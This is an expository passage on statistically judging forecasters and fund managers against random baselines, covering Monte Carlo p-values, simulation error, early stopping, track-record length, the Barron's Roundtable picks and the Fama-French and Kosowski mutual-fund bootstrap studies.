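About 10,000 random strategies is a sensible default for judging one forecaster. Far fewer can still give a valid test, but a tester who judges many forecasters at once may need more. In the earlier examples, Cowles made up 24 imaginary records with his cards, Arnott and colleagues simulated 100 monkeys, Knicker and colleagues redrew each venture portfolio 1,000 times, and Zhang drew 5,000 sets of exits.

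### Counting the real record

Suppose that $b$ of $m$ random strategies do at least as well as the forecaster. The Monte Carlo p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}.$$

The added ones stand for the forecaster's own record. If the forecaster has no skill and the random strategies match the record properly, the real record is one more draw from the null distribution, equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all $m+1$ records. With 99 random strategies there are 100 places, so an unskilled forecaster has a 5% chance of finishing in the top five. A forecaster in fifth place has four random strategies ahead, and the formula gives $(4+1)/(99+1)$, which is also 5%.

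Many researchers leave out the ones and report $b/m$. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found this mistake in many published methods and programs in genetics, where researchers shuffle group labels to test whether a gene behaves differently in two groups. The ratio $b/m$ is appealing because on average it equals the ideal p-value, the share that infinitely many random strategies would give. But it passes too many unskilled forecasters. With 20 random strategies and a 5% threshold, a forecaster passes if at most one random strategy does at least as well. An unskilled forecaster places first or second out of 21 by luck 9.5% of the time.

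With 1,000 random strategies, the false pass rate at the 5% threshold is only 5.1%. The problem returns at stricter thresholds, because about one unskilled forecaster in 1,000 will beat every random strategy and receive a p-value of zero, which passes any threshold. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes, each tested with 1,000 shuffles. About 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if none had any effect, and correcting for the number of tests could not remove them.

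A p-value should never be zero, because a random strategy might happen to make exactly the forecaster's choices. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, makes the same point about shuffled data, where the real arrangement is one of the possible ones. The earlier shuffle of seven buys and three sells had 120 arrangements, and the two that reached 4.0% included the forecaster's own. With a random sample, adding one to the numerator and denominator ensures that the real record is counted too. None of 10,000 random portfolios beat the market over the three years to the end of 2025, so the index's p-value against them is 1/10,001. If the true share of such portfolios were 3 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time.

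The test also needs a rule for random strategies that tie with the forecaster. With a fair coin, the chance of at least fourteen right out of twenty is 5.8%, which includes a 3.7% chance of exactly fourteen. Counting every tie against the forecaster keeps the test valid but makes skill harder to detect. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting*, recommend breaking ties at random, which would lower the 5.8% to 3.9% on average. Scores such as the average return rarely tie, so the choice matters mostly for counts of right and wrong calls.

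Random draws can also repeat one another or the real record, which makes the formula slightly too cautious when there are few possible versions. In Phipson and Smyth's example, two groups of five allow 252 arrangements. If none of 100 random shuffles does as well as the real data, the exact p-value is 0.0080, compared with 0.0099 from the formula. Ten picks from a list of 500 stocks allow nearly $10^{27}$ versions, so the difference is negligible.

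### Simulation error

Two testers who use the same rules but different random numbers will get slightly different values of $b$. Each random strategy does at least as well as the forecaster with probability $p$, the ideal p-value, so $b$ varies like the number of heads in $m$ tosses of a biased coin. The standard error of the estimate is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}.$$

Suppose that 60 of 1,000 random strategies do at least as well as the forecaster. The p-value is 61/1,001, or 0.061. The standard error is about 0.0075, which puts the ideal p-value roughly between 0.045 and 0.075. This range includes 0.05, so the tester cannot tell whether the forecaster would pass a 5% test with unlimited simulations. If 600 of 10,000 do at least as well, the p-value is 0.060, the standard error falls to 0.0024, and the range narrows to 0.055–0.065, so the forecaster narrowly fails the test.

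Stoepker and Castro (2024), in *Inference with Sequential Monte-Carlo Computation of p-values*, calculated that if the ideal p-value is 0.06, a test with 1,000 runs wrongly puts it below 0.05 about 7.8% of the time. With 10,000 runs, this would happen less than once in 100,000 tests.

A tester can also exploit this error. If they repeated the 1,000-run simulation five times and published only the lowest p-value, it would be below 0.05 about a third of the time. To prevent this, the tester can fix the number of runs in advance and publish the random seed (the starting number from which the program generates its draws), so that anyone can reproduce the result.

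| Random strategies | Smallest possible p-value | Standard error at p = 0.05 | Error relative to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.022 | 44% |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.0069 | 14% |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 0.0022 | 4.4% |
| 99,999 | 0.00001 | 0.0007 | 1.4% |

Ten times as many simulations make the smallest possible p-value ten times smaller but reduce the error only about threefold. Accuracy therefore becomes expensive. Hesterberg worked out how many runs would give a 95% chance of landing within 10% of an ideal p-value of 0.025, which means between 0.0225 and 0.0275. The allowed error of 0.0025 must cover 1.96 standard errors:

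$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.025 \times 0.975}{m}} \le 0.0025.$$

The test requires 14,982 runs, or about 15,000. The same calculation gives about 7,300 runs for a p-value of 0.05 and about 384,000 for 0.001. Smaller p-values require more runs because fewer random strategies do well enough to be counted.

Hesterberg recommends 10,000 runs for routine use, and more if the result is borderline. In 1993 Bradley Efron, who invented the bootstrap (a related method that resamples the data), suggested that 1,000 resamples were enough for a confidence interval. Hesterberg argues for more because computers are now much faster and two people who analyse the same data should not get substantially different answers.

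This accuracy matters less when the result is far from any threshold. In Zhang's simulation, 16% of 5,000 random sets did at least as well as the real exits, with a standard error of half a percentage point, so simulating a million sets would not have changed the conclusion.

### Why 99 runs can be enough for a valid test

A small simulation can still give a valid test. *Bootstrap Tests* (Davidson and MacKinnon, 2000) gives a minimum of 19 runs for a 5% threshold and 99 for a 1% threshold. With 19 runs, a forecaster passes only by beating all of them, which an unskilled forecaster does one time in twenty.

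The drawback is that whether a particular record passes depends partly on which random strategies are drawn. Marriott (1979), in *Barnard's Monte Carlo Tests*, called the boundary between significant and insignificant results "blurred", because a given score has only some probability of being significant. The next table shows the chance that a record passes at the 5% level when the tester uses the formula above.

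| Ideal p-value | Passes with 99 runs | Passes with 999 runs | Passes with unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 95% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| 0.04 | 64% | 93% | 100% |
| 0.06 | 28% | 8% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 3% | nearly 0% | 0% |

Across all unskilled forecasters the mistakes cancel, and exactly 5% pass. The mistakes do not cancel for a particular record, so Stoepker and Castro distinguish two kinds of validity. A test has the first kind if its error rate is right on average over all the records an unskilled forecaster could produce. It has the second if there is only a small chance that its result differs from the ideal test's on the one record at hand. The formula guarantees only the first kind.

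Using too few runs usually makes skilled forecasters less likely to pass. More of their records have an ideal p-value (the one infinitely many runs would give) just below 0.05 than just above it, so simulation error makes more records wrongly fail than wrongly pass. Davidson and MacKinnon measured this loss of power in simulated samples of four observations whose true average was above zero. At the 1% threshold, the ideal test detected the positive average 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a test with 99 runs. They estimated that keeping the loss below about one percentage point takes at least 399 runs at the 5% threshold and 1,499 at the 1% threshold. These figures come from one simple case, but they suggest that a few thousand runs are enough to decide whether a forecaster passes, though not necessarily to estimate the p-value accurately.

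Adding a few runs can also reduce power. Cha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power*, showed that power rises and falls in a sawtooth pattern as the number of runs grows. With 99 runs and a 5% threshold, a forecaster passes if at most four random strategies do at least as well. With 118 runs the limit is still four, although 19 more strategies could match or beat the forecaster. At 119 runs the limit rises to five. A record with an ideal p-value of 0.04 passes 64% of the time with 99 runs, 49% with 118, and 66% with 119.

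Cha and colleagues therefore recommend choosing $m$ so that $(m+1)$ times the threshold is a whole number, for example 99 or 999 rather than 100 or 1,000. The loss of power from ignoring this advice shrinks as $m$ grows. By their bound, using 1,000 runs instead of 999 at the 5% threshold reduces power by at most 0.3 percentage points, so the studies that drew 1,000 portfolios lost almost no power.

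### Stopping early

If half of the first 20 random strategies beat a forecaster, the forecaster is not going to pass a 5% test, and simulating another 9,979 is unnecessary. Besag and Clifford proposed a rule for stopping early in 1991. The tester draws random strategies one at a time and stops when a chosen number $h$ of them, say ten, have done at least as well as the forecaster, or when the simulation reaches a maximum number of runs. If the $h$-th such strategy arrives on run $\ell$, the p-value is $h/\ell$.

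This p-value is valid for the same reason as the ordinary one. It can be 0.05 or less only if the simulation reaches run 200, which means that at most nine of the first 199 random strategies did as well as the forecaster. An unskilled forecaster has a 5% chance of ranking in the top ten out of 200. With a maximum of 999 runs, testing an unskilled forecaster takes only about 56 runs on average.

Besag and Clifford's rule saves no runs on a very good record, because the tenth successful random strategy may never arrive. *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte-Carlo p-values* (Fischer, Barry and Ramdas, 2024) describes a simple way to stop early in that case too. At any point, the tester can calculate the p-value as if every future random strategy will match or beat the forecaster. If none of the first 190 has done as well and the next ten all do, the p-value will be 10/200, so the forecaster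 has already passed at 5% and the tester can stop. An ordinary test with 999 runs could not declare a pass before run 950. The drawback is that, at the 5% threshold, this rule gives the same verdict as an ordinary test with 199 runs and so has only that test's power.

Fischer and Ramdas generalise the idea by turning the test into a game. A gambler starts with one dollar and, before each run, bets on whether the random strategy will do worse than the forecaster. The payoffs are fair if the forecaster has no skill. In that case, the forecaster has an even chance of beating the first random strategy, so a gambler who stakes everything and wins has two dollars. The chance of winning the second run is then two in three, so another win brings the total to three dollars, and 19 straight wins bring it to 20. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 is at most one in 20, so the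 tester can declare a pass at the 5% threshold as soon as the gambler has 20 dollars.

Betting everything is in effect the same as the 19-run test. It is a poor approach because the tester loses all the money as soon as one random strategy does as well as the forecaster. Fischer and Ramdas develop betting methods that hold some money back, and these tend to stop sooner than Besag and Clifford's rule without losing power. They also let the tester stop for any reason and resume later, whereas Besag and Clifford's p-value is valid only at the stopping point their rule sets.

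The betting strategies can make it very unlikely that the verdict differs from the ideal test's, but Stoepker and Castro note that these strategies have no simple setting for choosing that probability directly. Gandy's 2009 method lets the tester set a limit on it. The simulation continues until the running share of successful random strategies is far enough from the threshold to keep the chance of a wrong verdict below that limit. *Detection of mean changes in partially observed functional data* (2025) uses a test of this type. If the ideal p-value equals the threshold, the simulation will probably never end.

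Stoepker and Castro compared several methods on data from an experiment with 20 plants, for which they could calculate the ideal p-value of 0.024 exactly. They used a 5% threshold.

| Method | Average number of runs | Wrongly failed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fischer and Ramdas's betting | 167 | 1.72% |
| Gandy | 885 | none seen |
| Stoepker and Castro's own | 1,821 | none seen |

They warn against choosing the fastest method from such a table, because the methods guarantee different things. Gandy's gives a reliable verdict, but the p-value it gives can be far too low. Their own method is slower because it produces a p-value that the tester can report, and the tester can limit the probability that this p-value is lower than the ideal one. The method also remains valid if the tester checks the result partway through and then continues.

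Stopping without a preset rule is riskier. A record with an ideal p-value of exactly 0.05 would beat the first 30 random strategies about 21% of the time, so 30 straight wins are not enough to be sure of the result. If no random strategy did as well as the forecaster, Gandy's method, with the chance of a wrong verdict set at 1 in 100,000, would stop after 256 runs, and Stoepker and Castro's after 339.

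Early stopping is most useful when each run is slow. *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation* (2026) uses a version of Besag and Clifford's rule because every run requires refitting a statistical model, and reports that the number of runs is typically far below the fixed budget. *CircaFMM* (2026), a method for finding genes with daily rhythms, uses the original rule for a similar reason. For a list of stock picks, each random strategy takes only a few lookups and additions, so a tester can usually run 99,999 without needing to stop early. Early stopping is more useful for a fund with tight limits, because each random portfolio may need many steps of a random walk, and for a study of thousands of forecasters, most of whom are far from the threshold.

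### Judging 24 forecasters

A tester who judges several forecasters needs a stricter threshold for each, since one of them may do well by luck. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of forecasters. For Cowles's 24 publications, a 5% threshold becomes 0.05/24, or about 0.0021. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(m+1)$, so $m+1$ must be at least 480 for anyone to pass. That requires at least 479 random strategies per forecaster, or 11,496 in total. Fischer and colleagues point out that the total grows roughly with the square of the number of forecasters, because each added forecaster requires another test and also increases the number of runs every test needs.

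With the minimum of 479 random strategies, a forecaster has to beat all of them to pass. Someone with an ideal p-value of 0.001, well inside the threshold, would do so only 62% of the time. With 9,599 random strategies each, the same forecaster could still pass if up to 19 did as well, and would do so more than 99% of the time.

With too few runs, reporting $b/m$ instead of $(b+1)/(m+1)$ would be a serious mistake here. If the tester drew 100 random strategies for each of 24 unskilled, independent forecasters and reported $b/m$, there would be a 21% chance that at least one forecaster received a p-value of zero and passed. With $(b+1)/(m+1)$, the lowest possible p-value would be 1/101, and none could pass.

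### The record stays the same length

More simulations bring the estimate closer to the ideal p-value, but they don't make the ideal p-value more informative. Hesterberg warns that resampling cannot overcome the weakness of a small sample, and neither can simulating more random strategies.

For the forecaster who got fourteen of twenty calls right, a million simulated coin-flippers would give a p-value of 0.0577, with a standard error of 0.0002. One more correct call would have changed the p-value by about 150 times that error. The extra runs also would not raise the test's power or correct a wrong baseline, such as a coin flip in a rising market.

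In Pauwels's test of the Morningstar lists, which used 1,000 random portfolios per quarter, the simulation error in the share of portfolios that beat a list was at most about 1.6 percentage points. Luck over the eleven quarters contributed an error of about nine points. Drawing 100,000 portfolios per quarter would have reduced the total uncertainty by little more than a tenth of a point.

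## How long must a track record be before skill can show?

In the earlier example of twenty calls, a forecaster with a 60% chance of getting each call right would have passed the coin test only about one time in eight. Reliably detecting the modest skill that most good forecasters might have takes hundreds of independent calls or decades of yearly returns.

A tester can calculate the required length in advance by assuming a level of skill and choosing two error rates. The calculations below use a one-sided 5% test and 80% power, so a forecaster with the assumed skill passes four times out of five.

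### Counting calls and counting years

Suppose a forecaster is right on 55% of calls and the baseline is 50%. Over 616 independent calls, someone without skill would get 308 right on average, with a standard deviation of 12.4. To pass, a forecaster must score 1.645 standard deviations above that average, or about 329 correct calls. The skilled forecaster averages 339 with nearly the same standard deviation, and so fails about one time in five. With only 100 calls, the same forecaster would fail about three times in four.

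If $q$ is the baseline's chance of being right and $r$ is the forecaster's, the number of calls needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{q(1-q)} + 0.842\sqrt{r(1-r)}}{r-q}\right)^2 ,$$

where 1.645 sets the 5% error rate and 0.842 sets the 80% power.

| Forecaster's true share of correct calls | Independent calls needed against a 50% baseline |
|---|---|
| 51% | 15,450 |
| 52% | 3,860 |
| 55% | 616 |
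| 60% | 150 |
| 70% | 36 |

Halving the advantage roughly quadruples the number of calls needed to detect it. A higher baseline also makes the test longer. If the forecaster always predicts a rise and 52% of the eligible stocks rise, detecting a 55% success rate takes about 1,710 calls, compared with 616 against a 50% baseline.

For a fund manager, the equivalent of the forecaster's advantage is the information ratio, the average excess return divided by its standard deviation. Over $n$ years, the average is $\sqrt{n}$ times the information ratio when measured in standard errors. It has to reach $1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487$, so

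$$n = \left(\frac{2.487}{\text{information ratio}}\right)^2 .$$

A manager whose yearly excess return averages half its standard deviation therefore needs a track record of about 25 years. If the average is a quarter of the standard deviation, it takes 99 years, and if the two are equal, about six. Measuring returns monthly does not shorten the record needed. The average monthly excess return is a twelfth of the yearly one, but the standard deviation is smaller only by a factor of $\sqrt{12}$, so the test needs 297 months, still about 25 years.

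A record with a measured Sharpe ratio of exactly 0.5 passes the 5% test after about 11 years. But a manager whose true ratio is 0.5 will have a measured ratio below that about half the time, so the test has only 50% power at 11 years. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists ignoring power and sample size among the common mistakes in judging investments. Among other tools, it recommends a minimum track record length, the amount of data needed before a result can be trusted. This length accounts for returns that don't follow a bell curve, since a strategy with rare large losses needs a longer record.

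### Simulated managers with known skill

The calculations assume that the test works as intended, which researchers can check by giving simulated managers skill and seeing whether the usual tests detect it.

Murphy (1980), in *Why No One Can Tell Who’s Winning*, simulated 100 portfolio managers over ten years. Ten were programmed to outperform in the long run, ten to underperform, and the other 80 were random. As a group, the outperformers earned more than twice as much as the underperformers, but individual outperformers were nearly impossible to identify. Six of the ten managers with the best results in the first five years were random. Over the full ten years, three managers had significantly positive alphas, and two of those were random.

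The test therefore identified at most one of the ten skilled managers. If a one-sided 5% test has 10% power after ten years, the managers' information ratio is only about 0.115, and reaching 80% power would take about 470 years. This estimate is rough, because one success in ten is compatible with power anywhere from nearly zero to more than 40%, but it fits Murphy's conclusion that the time required exceeds the managers' lifetimes.

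Kothari and Warner (2001), in *Evaluating Mutual Fund Performance*, tested standard performance measures on simulated funds that resembled real ones. The measures had little ability to detect an advantage of 3% a year, especially when a fund's style differed from that of the cap-weighted market.

An early draft, Kothari and Warner (1997), helps explain why. It simulated portfolios with no planted skill, forming one of 50 random stocks in each month from 1964 to 1991. It followed each portfolio for three years and replaced all its stocks every year. The 336 portfolios' alphas averaged 3.2% a year after adjustment for the market alone, and −1.2% after adjustment for company size and cheapness as well. Even on this second measure, individual alphas ran from about −19% to +12% a year, so an extra 3% from skill would hardly stand out.

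A random baseline corrects the false average alpha, because random portfolios with the same style have the same false alpha. It does not reduce the spread, which comes from the luck of holding particular stocks for three years.

*Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou, 2019) tests a popular method for estimating what share of funds have no skill, positive or negative, by planting alphas of several sizes in simulated funds. In its data, a typical fund's returns have a standard deviation of about 5% a month. The market and other factors explain about 80% of the variance, which leaves unexplained movements with a standard deviation of about 7.7% a year. The middle column of the table applies the formula above to that figure, and the last column gives the paper's results for funds with an average of 15 years of returns.

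| True alpha per year, above or below zero | Years needed for 80% power | Funds wrongly counted as having no skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 370 | 90% |
| 2% | 93 | 65% |
| 3.5% | 30 | about 30% |

Adding more funds did not make the estimates more accurate. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou compare this to estimating average weight with a biased scale, which gives the same error however many people step on it. Longer records improved accuracy, but slowly. When most funds had true alphas of 1% above or below zero, even 200 years of returns did not give accurate estimates.

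Skill is easier to detect in a list of dated calls than in a fund's overall returns. Kothari and Warner found that studying a fund's individual trades, with returns lined up by trade date, substantially improved statistical power. The return after each trade reflects one decision, while a fund's return mixes its new purchases with everything it already held. Suppose a forecaster's picks beat matched random picks by an average of 2 percentage points over a year, and the difference for a single pick has a standard deviation of 30 points. Detecting this skill would take about 1,390 independent picks, which is 56 years at 25 picks a year or 14 years at 100.

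### Why a hundred picks may count as seventeen

The 14 years assume that the picks are independent, which is rarely true of picks made together, since they may lean toward the same industries. If $m$ picks are made at the same time and the correlation between the outcomes of any two is $\rho$, they contain as much information as

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent picks. With a correlation of just 0.05, 100 picks a year are worth about 17 independent ones, and the 14 years become 83. However many picks the forecaster makes each year, they can never be worth more than $1/\rho$, or 20, so the test would take at least 70 years. Once a list is long, adding dates is much more useful than adding names.

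The same problem affects studies of many funds. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou's estimates varied about five times as much when they gave their simulated funds the shared movements they had estimated from real funds.

### The Barron's Roundtable

Since 1968, the US financial weekly Barron's has invited prominent money managers to an annual meeting to recommend stocks. Outsiders cannot attend, and the magazine publishes the recommendations an average of 11 trading days after the meeting. Dimitrov and Jain's *Yes, Virginia, there are Superstar Money Managers* covers all 3,472 recommendations to buy US-listed stocks that 80 participants made from 1968 to 2019. Because the list is complete, it avoids the selection effect.

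Over the 30 trading days after the meeting, the recommended stocks beat the S&P 500 by an average of 4.1 percentage points. To see how far this is from luck, Dimitrov and Jain calculated its t-statistic, the average divided by its standard error. A value above about 1.645 passes a one-sided 5% test. They did this in three ways:

- If every pick is independent, the t-statistic is 18.2.
- If the calculation allows picks from the same meeting to move together, which statisticians call clustering, it is 8.5.
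- If each meeting counts as one observation, the 3,472 picks become 52 yearly averages, and it is 8.7.

The drop from 18.2 to 8.5 means the picks contained about as much information as 750 independent ones. A correlation of roughly 0.04 between picks from the same meeting would be enough to cause this, because some meetings produced more than 100 picks.

The result survives easily because the advantage was large and consistent. It was negative in only five of the 52 years, and its average in each of four 13-year periods ranged from 3.3 to 5.1 points. The yearly averages have a mean of 4.0 points and a standard deviation of about 3.3, so a group with this advantage would need only about six meetings to reach 80% power.

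The evidence for individual participants is weaker than it looks, because picks made at the same meeting may be correlated. Of the 17 participants who made at least 50 recommendations, 15 beat the index, 14 of them significantly if all their picks are independent. Peter Lynch's 628 picks from 1986 to 1995 had a t-statistic of 9.2. He averaged about 63 picks a meeting, so a correlation of 0.04 between picks from the same meeting would reduce it to about 4.9, and a correlation of 0.1 to about 3.4. Meryl Witmer made 54 picks from 2002 to 2019, only about three a year, so her t-statistic of 3.9 would hardly change.

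### A random baseline for the Roundtable

Dimitrov and Jain compared the picks with an index and with factor models, not with random picks. A matched random baseline would keep the 52 meeting dates, the number of picks at each (from 13 in 1968 to 244 in 1987) and the 30-day holding period. It would replace each pick with a random stock listed on the same exchanges on that date, with a similar market value, recent return and tendency to move with the market. The tester would then average the returns of the whole list and repeat the draw about 10,000 times.

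The matching matters because the recommended stocks differed from the index. Half of the companies were worth about $1 billion or less, and the factor models show a lean toward smaller companies. When Dimitrov and Jain adjusted for such traits, the 30-day advantage fell from about 3.6 points to 2.8. Matched random lists would therefore probably have beaten the index by a little under one point, so most of the managers' lead would remain.

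The tester would also have to preserve the correlation between picks. A single pick's 30-day excess return had a standard deviation of about 13 points, so the average of 3,472 independent replacements would have a standard deviation of only about 0.23 points, compared with the clustered standard error of 0.49. Part of the difference comes from years when small companies did much better or worse than the index, and random lists of similar stocks would share those swings. But if the managers had crowded into one industry, independent draws would spread across many, and the simulated averages would vary too little. Drawing each replacement from the same industry as the original pick would fix this, but it would give the managers no credit for choosing the industry.

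### When the clock starts

Prem Jain had reached a very different conclusion in an earlier study of the Roundtable. In *An Analysis of the Recommendations of the Superstar Money Managers at Barron's* (1995), Desai and Jain examined the picks from 1968 to 1991. The stocks earned an abnormal return of 1.91% between the meeting and publication, about two weeks later, but essentially zero over the one to three years after publication. Desai and Jain concluded that readers would not benefit from following the advice. According to Dimitrov and Jain, they also concluded that there was no evidence of superior skill.

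The longer data set shows the same pattern when the clock starts at publication.

| Period measured | Lead over the S&P 500 | t, independent picks | t, clustered by meeting | t, one average per meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days from the meeting | 4.1 points | 18.2 | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| 250 trading days from the meeting | 4.3 points | 6.1 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Meeting until the day before publication | 1.5 points | 11.1 | 5.3 | 6.1 |
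| 250 trading days after publication day | 1.3 points | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The 1.3-point lead in the last row passes a one-sided 5% test if the picks are assumed to be independent, but fails it under the other two treatments of dependence.

Publication is the right starting date for judging whether the advice was useful, because readers could buy only after it. The meeting is the better starting date for judging the managers' skill, because they had made their choices by then, but it also credits them with any price rise that their recommendations caused. On publication day, the stocks beat the index by 1.5 points, a jump much like those that followed the Wall Street Journal's dartboard column. Participants could also buy one another's picks in the days after the meeting, and trading in the stocks was heaviest during the first 30 days.

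Dimitrov and Jain argue that the rise reflected real information because it did not reverse. The lead was 4.1 points after both 30 and 60 days, and 4.3 after 250. This is reasonable evidence against a large reversal, but the test has little power to detect a small one. The clustered standard error for the year after publication is about 1.8 points, so the true change over that year could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 2 points to a gain of nearly 5. That range includes a complete reversal of the publication-day jump, which would take more than 400 annual meetings to detect with 80% power.

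## How is the bar set when the best of many records is judged?

Suppose 24 forecasters have no skill, and each takes a test that an unskilled forecaster passes 5% of the time. If their records are independent, all 24 fail with probability $0.95^{24}$, or 29%, so at least one passes 71% of the time. A magazine that profiles the best of the 24 will therefore usually find someone whose record looks skilled. To judge that person fairly, a tester has to compare the best real record with the best of 24 random ones.

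### Simulating the winner

If each of the 24 forecasters makes twenty right-or-wrong calls, each run of the simulation has 24 people flip a coin twenty times each. The tester records the highest score in each of 10,000 runs. The winner gets at least fourteen right in about 76% of runs, at least fifteen in 39%, at least sixteen in 13% and at least seventeen in 3%. A forecaster judged alone passes a 5% test with fifteen correct calls, but the best of 24 needs seventeen.

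| Forecasters judged | Correct calls the best one needs, out of 20 | Chance that a given forecaster who is right 70% of the time reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 42% |
| 5 | 16 | 24% |
| 24 | 17 | 11% |
| 100 | 18 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 19 | 0.8% |

As the group grows, the threshold for the best record rises slowly, but the chance of detecting a skilled forecaster falls quickly. With records this short, a tester who searches a large group will almost certainly miss a skilled member of it.

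Records usually differ in length, and a short record can look perfect by luck. A coin gets five out of five 3% of the time and twenty out of twenty about once in a million. The tester should therefore convert each score into a p-value against that forecaster's own matched random baseline, and compare the smallest p-value in the real group with the smallest in each simulated group. If the records are independent, a formula replaces the second simulation. When the best of $N$ forecasters has a p-value of $p$, the corrected value is

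$$1-(1-p)^N .$$

A p-value of 0.01 for a single record becomes 0.21 if that record is the best of 24. Among the 80 participants in the Barron's Roundtable, the best record would need a t-statistic of about 3.2, compared with 1.645 for one person judged alone. Peter Lynch's t-statistic was 9.2, and adjusting for picks that moved together lowers it to between 3.4 and 4.9. He still passes, though narrowly at the lower end.

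When 24 forecasters copy one another, they produce fewer than 24 independent records. If they all made identical calls, there would be only one distinct record, and the chance of a false pass would return to 5%. Treating similar records as independent therefore makes a test of the single best record too strict, but it makes a test that counts good records too lenient, because one piece of shared luck can lift dozens of records at once, which almost never happens in independent simulations. This difference mattered a great deal for mutual funds.

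### Resampling the history of every fund

Random portfolios require a list of eligible stocks and a set of limits for each fund, but a researcher studying thousands of funds may have only their monthly returns. The bootstrap instead turns each fund's own return history into that of an unskilled fund with the same risks. Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues (2005; final version 2006) used it on US stock funds in *Can Mutual Fund "Stars" Really Pick Stocks?*. Fama and French (2010) used a different version in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* and reached a much gloomier conclusion. Their version works as follows.

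1. Estimate each fund's alpha and its t-statistic.
2. Subtract the fund's alpha from each of its monthly returns. The fund now has an alpha of exactly zero, but its returns are as volatile as before.
3. Draw 273 months at random from the 273 months between January 1984 and September 2006. Some months come up several times, and about 37% don't come up at all. Every fund, and every factor, uses the same draw.
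4. Estimate all the alphas and t-statistics again from the drawn months and rank the funds.
5. Repeat 10,000 times, then compare each place in the real ranking with the same place in the simulated ones.

For example, ignoring factor exposures, a fund's returns in four months might be +2%, −1%, −3% and +2% after the subtraction, which average zero. If months 1, 4, 4 and 2 are drawn, the average is +1.25%, purely by luck. A second fund with similar stocks might have returns of +1%, 0%, −2% and +1%, and the same draw gives it an average of +0.75%. Using the same draw for both funds makes them lucky together, as they would be in reality.

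The ranking uses t-statistics because a ranking by alpha tends to put risky funds at both ends. Kosowski and colleagues describe 1,000 unskilled funds, a tenth of which are about two and a half times as volatile as the rest. About nine of the ten highest alphas would belong to the volatile tenth.

Fama and French ran the test on 3,156 funds, once on returns after all costs and once after adding back the funds' published expenses. The table gives t-statistics at several places in the ranking. The 95th percentile, for example, is the value that 5% of funds exceed.

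| Percentile | Average in simulations | Real, after costs | Simulations with a lower value | Real, before expenses | Simulations with a lower value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | −1.32 | −2.34 | 0.05% | −1.72 | 6% |
| 50th | −0.01 | −0.62 | 0.04% | −0.06 | 39% |
| 90th | 1.30 | 1.01 | 8% | 1.59 | 90% |
| 95th | 1.68 | 1.54 | 31% | 2.04 | 92% |
| 99th | 2.45 | 2.47 | 57% | 3.03 | 97% |

An alpha of zero after costs means that a manager picks stocks just well enough to cover the fund's costs. Most funds fell well short of that. Funds around the 90th percentile beat their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year over their time in the sample, but luck alone would usually have produced even better results at that rank. Only the top 3% or so did about as well as the simulated funds. Before expenses, the best funds did better than expected from luck alone and the worst did worse, which suggests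 that some managers pick stocks well and others badly.

Fama and French estimated how much skill this implies by repeating the simulation with each fund given a true alpha drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. A standard deviation of 1.25% a year best reproduced the extremes of the real ranking, and values from 0.75% to 1.75% were plausible. At 1.25%, about one fund in six would have a true alpha above 1.25% a year before expenses, and about one in 40 would be above 2.5%.

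These differences are small compared with the effect of luck, since a typical fund's alpha has a standard error of 3.4% a year. If the estimates are right, the variance due to luck is more than seven times the variance due to skill, so a fund with a measured alpha of 10% a year before expenses has an expected true alpha of only about 1.2%. The group's returns can therefore show that skill exists even when there is little evidence about any one fund's skill.

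### Why the two bootstraps disagreed

Kosowski and colleagues had found much more skill. Among 1,788 funds with at least five years of returns between 1975 and 2002, their simulations predicted that luck alone would give nine an alpha above 10% a year after costs, but 29 had one that high. By this count about 20 of the 29 had real skill, although the method can't show which ones. The skill was mostly in funds that buy growth stocks, and it was stronger before 1990.

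The two methods differ mainly in how they resample returns. Kosowski and colleagues' main method resampled each fund's unexplained returns separately and kept the factor returns in their historical order, so it left out any luck that funds shared for reasons outside the model. Fama and French changed one element at a time to find out which ones mattered. At the 95th percentile after costs, they calculated the percentage of simulations that fell below the real value. Luck alone would typically give about 50%, and a figure near 100% would be strong evidence of skill.

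| Test | Simulations below the real 95th percentile |
|---|---|
| Kosowski and colleagues' own result, 1975–2002 | over 99% |
| Same period and rules for including funds, but all funds resampled together | 82% |
| Same period, with Fama and French's rules for including funds | 68% |
| Fama and French's rules, 1984–2006 | 24% |

Resampling the funds together accounts for the first drop. The second comes from requiring funds to have 60 months of returns, which leaves out many that failed early. The last and largest comes from the choice of years. Fama and French suggest that skilled managers may have lost their advantage or left for hedge funds, that many mediocre newcomers may have made them harder to detect, or that the older data may be biased.

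Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017) applied the methods of Kosowski and colleagues and of Fama and French to UK funds. Under both, the average manager did not outperform after fees. Before fees, 95% of managers failed to beat luck under Kosowski and colleagues' method, and all of them failed under Fama and French's.

To check the tests' accuracy, Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, removed the alphas from real fund returns, added skill to funds of their choice, and counted how often each method detected it. When they added no skill to 186 funds from 1984 to 1988, Kosowski and colleagues' method should have falsely detected skill in 5% of cases. The actual rate ranged from 8.5% for the single best fund to 23.2% for the 90th percentile. Harvey and Liu attribute the excess mainly to the separate treatment of factor returns and fund returns.

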